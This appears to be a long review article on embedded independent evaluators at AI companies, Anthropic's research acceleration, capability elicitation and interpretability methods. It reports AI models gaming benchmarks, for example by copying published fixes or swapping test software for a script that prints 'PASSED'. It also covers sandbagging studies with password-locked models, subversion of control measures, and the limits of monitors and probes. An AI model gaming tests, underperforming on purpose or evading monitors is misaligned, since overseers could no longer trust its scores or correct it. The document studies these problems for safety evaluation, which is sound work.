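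Anthropic gave the six-member team company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company cannot veto what the team publishes. However, it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

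A review that METR published five days after the announcement shows how much the terms had changed, because the reviewers had agreed to the work before the new arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or block it entirely. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers had to trust that Anthropic would also have allowed a harsher review to appear.

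### Narrower agreements at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. The agreements that OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce are more limited. OpenAI lets assessors use "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise.

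Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will look for signs that models try to undermine the measures meant to align or control them, and check whether anyone would notice. Under Apollo Research's published terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

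Conversations with employees come under a stricter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo Research that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo Research cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or it can be established independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

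Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see selected tests, many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, and a few models, including at least one that is internal-only. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which removes much of the public benefit of having evaluators on site, since the public has no other way to learn about those models. But OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

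METR will begin its work at OpenAI by examining misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good outputs. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which may be useful to OpenAI but is less of a check on it.

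The table compares the main terms of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Scope | Duration | Payment and support | Company's control over publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Top internal models, raw written reasoning, information on internal use and monitoring | One-month assessment window | Access and tokens | No veto over the public report; approval of non-public facts; silent exit | METR and METR |
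| METR team at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with the company's risk team | Ongoing | Hardware and workspace | No veto; some redactions | 春夏冬, Boero and EconoTimes |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Four months | Tools and compute for testing | Redaction of confidential information, but not for being unfavourable | Apollo Research and Mowshowitz |
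| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected alignment tests, transcripts and a handful of models | Six weeks | No payment; compute, devices and workspace | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Transluce |

Evaluators had already set out what they considered acceptable. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

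1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Each company admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies may request redactions only within a limited period, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
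4. Companies do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except to customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

OpenAI's programme does well on the second condition, and Transluce can contact the board committee directly. The programme falls short on the fifth, because Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can also request the redaction of any non-public information, a much wider category than the letter allows. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the letter in a personal capacity eight weeks before Transluce announced these terms. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

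### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

The best evidence of what deep access can add comes from a study METR had begun before Anthropic's October announcement. The study examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, new capabilities could arrive faster than the company can test for them or build safeguards.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a person-year in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI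 in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's longer list of the data, which includes Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. If *b*₁ is the number of points gained per year in the earlier period and *b*₂ the number in the later one, the acceleration is their ratio:

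*r* = *b*₂ / *b*₁

METR estimates *r* at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before.

The confidence interval reflects the noise in the data under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is outside the original interval. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Which explanation is correct matters at least as much as the statistical noise.

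METR also considers other evidence and judges overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

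An outsider could have calculated a similar ratio from public models, but with less confidence. Mowshowitz points out that the public scores could also reflect one sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no change in the underlying pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

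Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up research but had not doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the internal version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. The public report's "less than 2" was technically accurate, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

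The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that METR's review caused the change.

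### What the redactions cost

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

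Readers cannot judge how strong the missing evidence is. The redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might stop research from accelerating further. Without it, a reader can assess the claim that progress has sped up but has little basis for judging how long the speed-up will last. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public part. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another team with the same files might have settled on a noticeably different number.

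Anthropic has a serious reason for secrecy. A detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research could help its competitors do the same, and might increase the risk METR was studying. One possible compromise is to let more people check the evidence in private. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report. A second evaluation team with the same access would also help, since agreement between two teams would be stronger evidence than one team's findings.

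### Are embedded evaluators independent?

The plan drew criticism before it began. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues in reply that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for such a role.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

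METR's record is a partial answer, because social ties did not stop it from publishing an embarrassing review of Anthropic's work in May 2026 (METR, 2026). METR found that an earlier Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR did eventually accept the report's conclusion, but on other evidence, including its own tests.

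METR acknowledges in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR still stands by its conclusions. A reader might reasonably trust the main findings of such a report while suspecting that some less flattering details are missing.

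Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies vary. METR took no payment for the study at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, but Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A large firm with many clients might meet these criteria, though it would still have a reason to keep a valuable customer happy. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

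Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A company can also reduce an evaluator's access without ending it. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the scope of their pilot. Researchers from Nightingale said the limits might prevent Apollo Research from reaching a definitive finding.

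The evaluators' main protection is the right to publicise such limits. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. A company that refuses a reasonable request will therefore harm its reputation somewhat. This is an improvement on METR's earlier pilot, where a company could leave unnoticed, but it works only if the company would find refusing more embarrassing than what the evaluators might discover.

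Staffing is a simpler problem. METR's study took about half a person-year to answer one question about one company, and the answer still had a wide range of uncertainty. Six people cannot examine every training run, deployment and safeguard at a frontier developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Accenture's investment could provide more people, but it also makes the money question more pressing.

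### Access without agreed standards of evidence

Even a large, independent team with every permission would have to decide what to look for and what would count as proof. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this objection in its title and examines how to make the results useful now that companies have promised evaluators access. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

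Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the term "auditing" is premature. An accountant checks a company's books against established rules, but AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark might only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that the evidence itself should be public, because standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. By that reasoning, a report with most of its key evidence redacted may inform the public about one company but do little to help the field agree on methods.

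Apollo Research proposes to start from specific claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that align or control it or its successors:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that it has no propensity to do so.
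- It never attempted subversion during internal use.
- The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The pilot at OpenAI follows this list. Evaluators can check each claim against particular records, such as the rewards used in training, test transcripts, logs of internal use, and the output of monitors. Failure is also easier to recognise, since one confirmed attempt in the logs would disprove the claim about internal use.

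Confirming that claim is much harder. An empty log could mean that the model never attempted subversion, or that the monitors missed it. The evaluator therefore has to establish how well the monitors detect subversion before treating an empty log as strong evidence that none occurred. A developer who provides the logs but restricts work on the monitors may leave the evaluator unable to support either claim. Whether an evaluator has enough access therefore depends on the claim under examination as well as the permissions granted.

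### Pledges and legal duties

Most of this depends on promises. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, which suggests a company can keep the pledge while offering much less than employee-like access. Mowshowitz says former OpenAI safety researchers nevertheless considered the conditions unacceptable.

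*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315, a state law signed in July 2026. The law is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Until then, no such state law will require a developer to keep an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

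## Drawing out what the system can do

Evaluators who have access to a model still have to get it to perform. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which the same model and harness scored 19.1% with a minimal version of the adapter, the code that connects the harness to the test, and 73.4% with a full version. An evaluator who tried only the minimal adapter would have reported that the model was weak, although the low score was mostly due to the adapter.

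A low score can mean that the model cannot do the tasks or that the evaluator's set-up was inadequate. To find out which, evaluators can improve the set-up and see whether the score rises. They usually start with the harness and tools, then raise the token budget and the number of attempts. If they have the access, they can also remove the model's refusals and train it on the task.

### Harness and tools

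Harnesses differ in the tools they give the model. Liu and Han compared three of them. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, offers only a command line, while Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files.

They also shorten the record of a long run, which engineers call compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and long tasks produce more than fits. A harness with compaction replaces the early steps with a summary and continues, while mini-SWE-agent ends the run. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's cyber ranges (simulated networks for the model to attack) when the harness used compaction to preserve the relevant context, so a test without compaction would underrate the model.

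Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters in general. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real projects. But most such comparisons use one run per harness, and scores from ten runs of an unchanged set-up can differ by up to 6 points.

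Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in all three harnesses on an older set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. On the easier tasks, they could rule out a difference between harnesses of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

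The exceptions were large. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue responses that reached the length limit. It led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. So an evaluator can't assume that a harness that suits one model will suit another. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that the benefit of complex harnesses generally shrinks as models become more capable. But both studies concern programming, and GPT-5.5's results suggest that the harness still matters for strong models when a task exceeds the context window.

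METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a harness and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the main test on separate tasks, to avoid tuning the harness to them. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding harness, because users are likely to rely on it. It also recommends giving the model the tools that a capable user would reasonably have.

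### Token budget

UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish the attack with a budget under 30 million tokens. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in later tests, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. On UK AISI's cyber ranges, a tenfold increase in token budget brought gains of up to 59%.

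Longer tasks need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, UK AISI compared the time a skilled human would take with the fewest tokens any model had needed. Tasks that would take a human ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. This distorts the time horizon, a common measure of capability defined as the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete with a chosen probability. For the strongest models on UK AISI's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

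Raising the success rate further becomes expensive. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds 3 points, for example, another 15 points require five doublings, or 32 times the budget. A run with a limit of 50 million tokens still costs only about $10 on average, but a test of 100 tasks with ten runs each would cost about $10,000.

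The benefit also depends on the kind of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five public benchmarks. The table shows the average gain beyond the top of the usual range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
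| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their budgets were already large. HealthBench is a better example of a test where more tokens do not help, since its budget grew more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely. UK AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

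### Repeated attempts

A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if its user can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. One success takes 1/0.02 = 50 tries on average, so at $10 a try the expected cost per success is $500. A 95% chance of success would take about 150 tries and cost $1,500. Many attackers could afford these sums, so a 2% success rate can matter even though it looks negligible in a table of results.

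Irregular, a security firm that worked with UK AISI on the budget experiments, proposes reporting cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget per attempt is very small, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go into attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a reasonable guide to what an economical attacker would choose, but a model tested at that budget can still fail the hardest tasks it could solve with a larger one. UK AISI found that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

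The formula applies only if the tries are independent and have the same chance of success. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of runs across 100 tasks. If it has a 2% chance on every task, it should solve about 64 of them at least once when given 50 tries at each. If it always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98, it will still solve only two. Real models fall in between. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Evaluators should therefore estimate *p* and apply the formula for each task separately, then average the results. They also need enough runs per task. METR normally makes six, and six failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%.

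The user also has to recognise a correct answer when the system produces one. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they were not. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates the benefit to a user without the answer key, who would have to pick one answer, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any of the answers was right.

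Hackers can usually tell when they have broken into a network, but someone with 50 different laboratory procedures might have to test each of them to find one that works. If each test costs $100, the expected cost per success rises from $500 to $5,500. Failed attempts can also have consequences. UK AISI's ranges simulate undefended networks, but a real defender might notice the first few attempts and block the rest.

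### Refusals and training on the task

Refusals can hide a model's abilities, so evaluators should count them in their results. OpenAI wants reports to state how many samples refusals affected. Charnock and colleagues note that the model's written reasoning can help distinguish a refusal from a real inability. The most direct check is to repeat the test on a helpful-only version of the model.

Removing refusals does not guarantee full performance, so evaluators may also fine-tune the model on examples of the task. To measure how well this works, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training language models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They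 then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password on 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, a bug-finding task and a multiple-choice test.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice test took a few hundred, probably because each answer contains so little information. The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers improved performance but often left it far below the level the model reached with the password, however many answers the researchers added.

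The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. It recovered most of the ability in programming and bug-finding but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. Evaluators could face both problems with a frontier model that is better at a task than any human who might demonstrate it.

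*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) repeated the idea with a 70-billion-weight model. Prompting was unreliable, but training on one correct demonstration of the task always restored the hidden ability. On one set of hacking challenges, this training raised a locked model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The training had evidently done more than undo the lock, and it sometimes improved models that were hiding nothing by about 10 points. A score after fine-tuning therefore measures what someone who can train the model could achieve, which is the right measure for an open-weight model but may be more than ordinary users could achieve.

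The demonstrations have to come from tasks on which the model is underperforming. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, but that training on a subject they had never locked did little. Taylor and colleagues' model underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and training it on other tasks did not change its hacking score.

Fine-tuning is not always the strongest method, either. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), a password-locked Mistral model scored 57.8% when the prompt included five worked examples, but 39.2% and 28.2% on average after two kinds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked better on a model whose ability the researchers had suppressed with circuit-breaking, producing a score of more than 55%, compared with 26.8% for the five examples. Evaluators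 should try several methods and then repeat the best one on fresh runs, since the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

### Scores that are wrong

Better elicitation also gives a model more chances to cheat. METR's time horizon shows how much this can matter. METR fits a curve to the results, in which *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer:

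P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

When a task's length *t* equals the model's horizon *h*, the model has an even chance of success. Long tasks are scarce, so a few false successes among them can change *h* a lot. This helps explain how not counting reward hacks as successes could cut GPT-5.4's horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. METR looks for such cases by searching run records with language models and keywords and by reading some records by hand. Several people review each suspicious run before METR changes its score.

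Reviewers have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if it counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting cheating runs as failures can underrate the model, because it might also have been able to do the tasks honestly.

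A better solution is to close the loophole and test again. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a revision of SWE-bench Pro, took this approach after finding that a frontier model had copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. About a third of the 351 successes were therefore false, but scoring them all as failures would have been a larger error.

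Blocking GitHub was not enough, because the old set-up graded each solution on the same virtual machine the model had used. A program that did none of the work could replace the testing software with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks. Dan and colleagues now cut off all network access except to the model, and apply each solution to a fresh copy of the project before grading it.

Copying a published answer is also a form of contamination, in which the model finds or remembers an answer instead of working it out. Evaluators can detect copying from records of network use. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of early trials with web access, and discarded those runs. Remembered answers are harder to detect. OpenAI suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it, and using private or newly written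 tasks where possible. SWE-bench Pro's original fixes are public, so Claude Opus 5's score of 99.4% on the revised version may still include some remembered answers.

Broken tasks can make a score too low or too high. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks. In one, the instructions led models to report a program's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample", so correct work failed. In another, the test was so weak that a function that always returned "false" could pass.

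Failures by strong models are a good place to look for such faults. The team had AI systems compare each task's instructions with its tests and examine why four combinations of model and harness had failed. Human engineers then judged every flagged task, because the AI systems were sometimes wrong. When the engineers rewrote an instruction, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. The team also confirmed that each task's reference solution passed and that an empty submission failed.

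Deliberate underperformance can also lower a score, and it is harder to detect because the failures may look like honest mistakes.

### Comparisons, lower bounds and ceilings

The best set-up depends on the claim being tested. To compare models, evaluators should give them the same tasks, harness and budget, so that differences in score reflect the models. To allow such comparisons, UK AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple harness. It acknowledges that this set-up understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

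A shared harness still favours some models over others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that model rankings agreed far more closely across harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard (an agreement score of 0.852) than on OnlineMind2Web (0.151). An evaluator who used only one harness on OnlineMind2Web could easily have ranked the wrong model first. The paper recommends testing the same models in several harnesses. A shared token budget can also hide progress, because newer models generally gain more from extra tokens.

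To estimate a model's maximum ability, evaluators need to adapt the harness, tools and budget to that model. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or about 0.3 points per doubling. By this test, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens and for all ten models tested on UK AISI's hacking tasks at 50 million.

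A flat curve may only mean that the harness has stopped helping, that a time limit is ending the runs, or that the test has no harder tasks left. Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in UK AISI's hacking suite on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. The longest would take a human 12 hours. Because the model completed these tasks every time, the result doesn't set an upper limit on its ability.

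An evaluator can reasonably call a score a ceiling only if more resources no longer raise it, other elicitation methods add nothing, and the remaining failures reflect a real lack of ability. Even then, the ceiling applies only to stated resources and methods, such as those of a likely attacker. A lower bound can be enough to justify restricting a model if it is above the danger threshold, because it already shows the ability. A lower bound below the threshold does not show that the model is safe to release.

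## Examining the model's internals

Evaluators with white-box access can try to tell sandbagging from a real lack of ability by reading or changing what happens inside the model. This is hard because they can have every number in a model and still not understand how it works.

### Why the weights do not explain the model

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so an inspector can usually find out what each part is for. A neural network's weights come from training, so an inspector has no comparable way to find out what each one is for. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands for every token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that these lists contain rich information about the model's computations but are opaque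 to a human reader. This is partly because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number to help represent many unrelated things.

A model's weights determine how likely it is to give any particular response to a given prompt. In general, though, the only known way to find out is to run the model, and nobody can run it on every prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe. So even someone with a complete copy of the weights can't list all the situations in which the model would misbehave. Internal methods have narrower aims, such as finding a sign of deception in one answer or a trace of an ability that training suppressed.

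### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build one for deception, Taylor and colleagues told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, and followed this with a true or false statement. They recorded the activations and fitted a probe to separate the two groups. For an activation made up of the numbers *h*₁ to *h*_d, the probe calculates a score:

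*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_d*h*_d + *b*

Fitting means choosing the probe's weights *w* and the constant *b* so that dishonest examples score high and honest ones low. The evaluators then ran the probe on the model's test answers, averaged the scores over each answer, and compared these averages with scores from harmless conversations.

A probe picks up whatever separates its training examples, which may not be deception. Taylor and colleagues' probes reacted strongly to double negatives and to answers that repeated the options of a multiple-choice question. One honest model also looked suspicious when compared with a small set of harmless conversations, but not when compared with a larger and more varied set. A useful check is to instruct the model to underperform and see whether the probe's score rises. Based on this check, the evaluators correctly discarded the probes for one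 model.

Rare misbehaviour causes trouble even for an excellent probe. Suppose a probe catches 99% of bad runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones, and that one run in 10,000 is bad. A million runs then contain 100 bad ones, of which the probe catches 99. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good runs, or 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

Catching the last bad run would hardly change this figure. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 50%. Adding a second probe with the same error rates would do the same, if both probes had to agree and their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a writing habit such as using double negatives could trigger false alarms in both.

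### Sparse autoencoders and written descriptions

A probe looks for one thing that the evaluator has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits an activation into parts, called features, without anyone naming them beforehand. It learns a large dictionary of directions **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation **h** from a few of them:

**h** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

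Most of the strengths *f* are zero for any one activation. Another AI system usually labels each feature based on the passages that activate it most. The evaluator gets a list of the most active features and their labels.

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary may lack the relevant concept, and its feature labels are easy to over-read. When Taylor and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to two underperforming models, they found active features connected with programming errors, hedging and refusal. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the unmodified model was labelled as explaining why the assistant cannot fulfil an unethical request, although the model had not openly refused anything. An evaluator who saw only that model might have accused it of sandbagging.

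Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replace the list of features with a paragraph of text. They consist of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation **h** into a description. The second, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation **ĥ**. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared distance between the two small:

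loss = ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²

The idea is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain much of the same information. The versions by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

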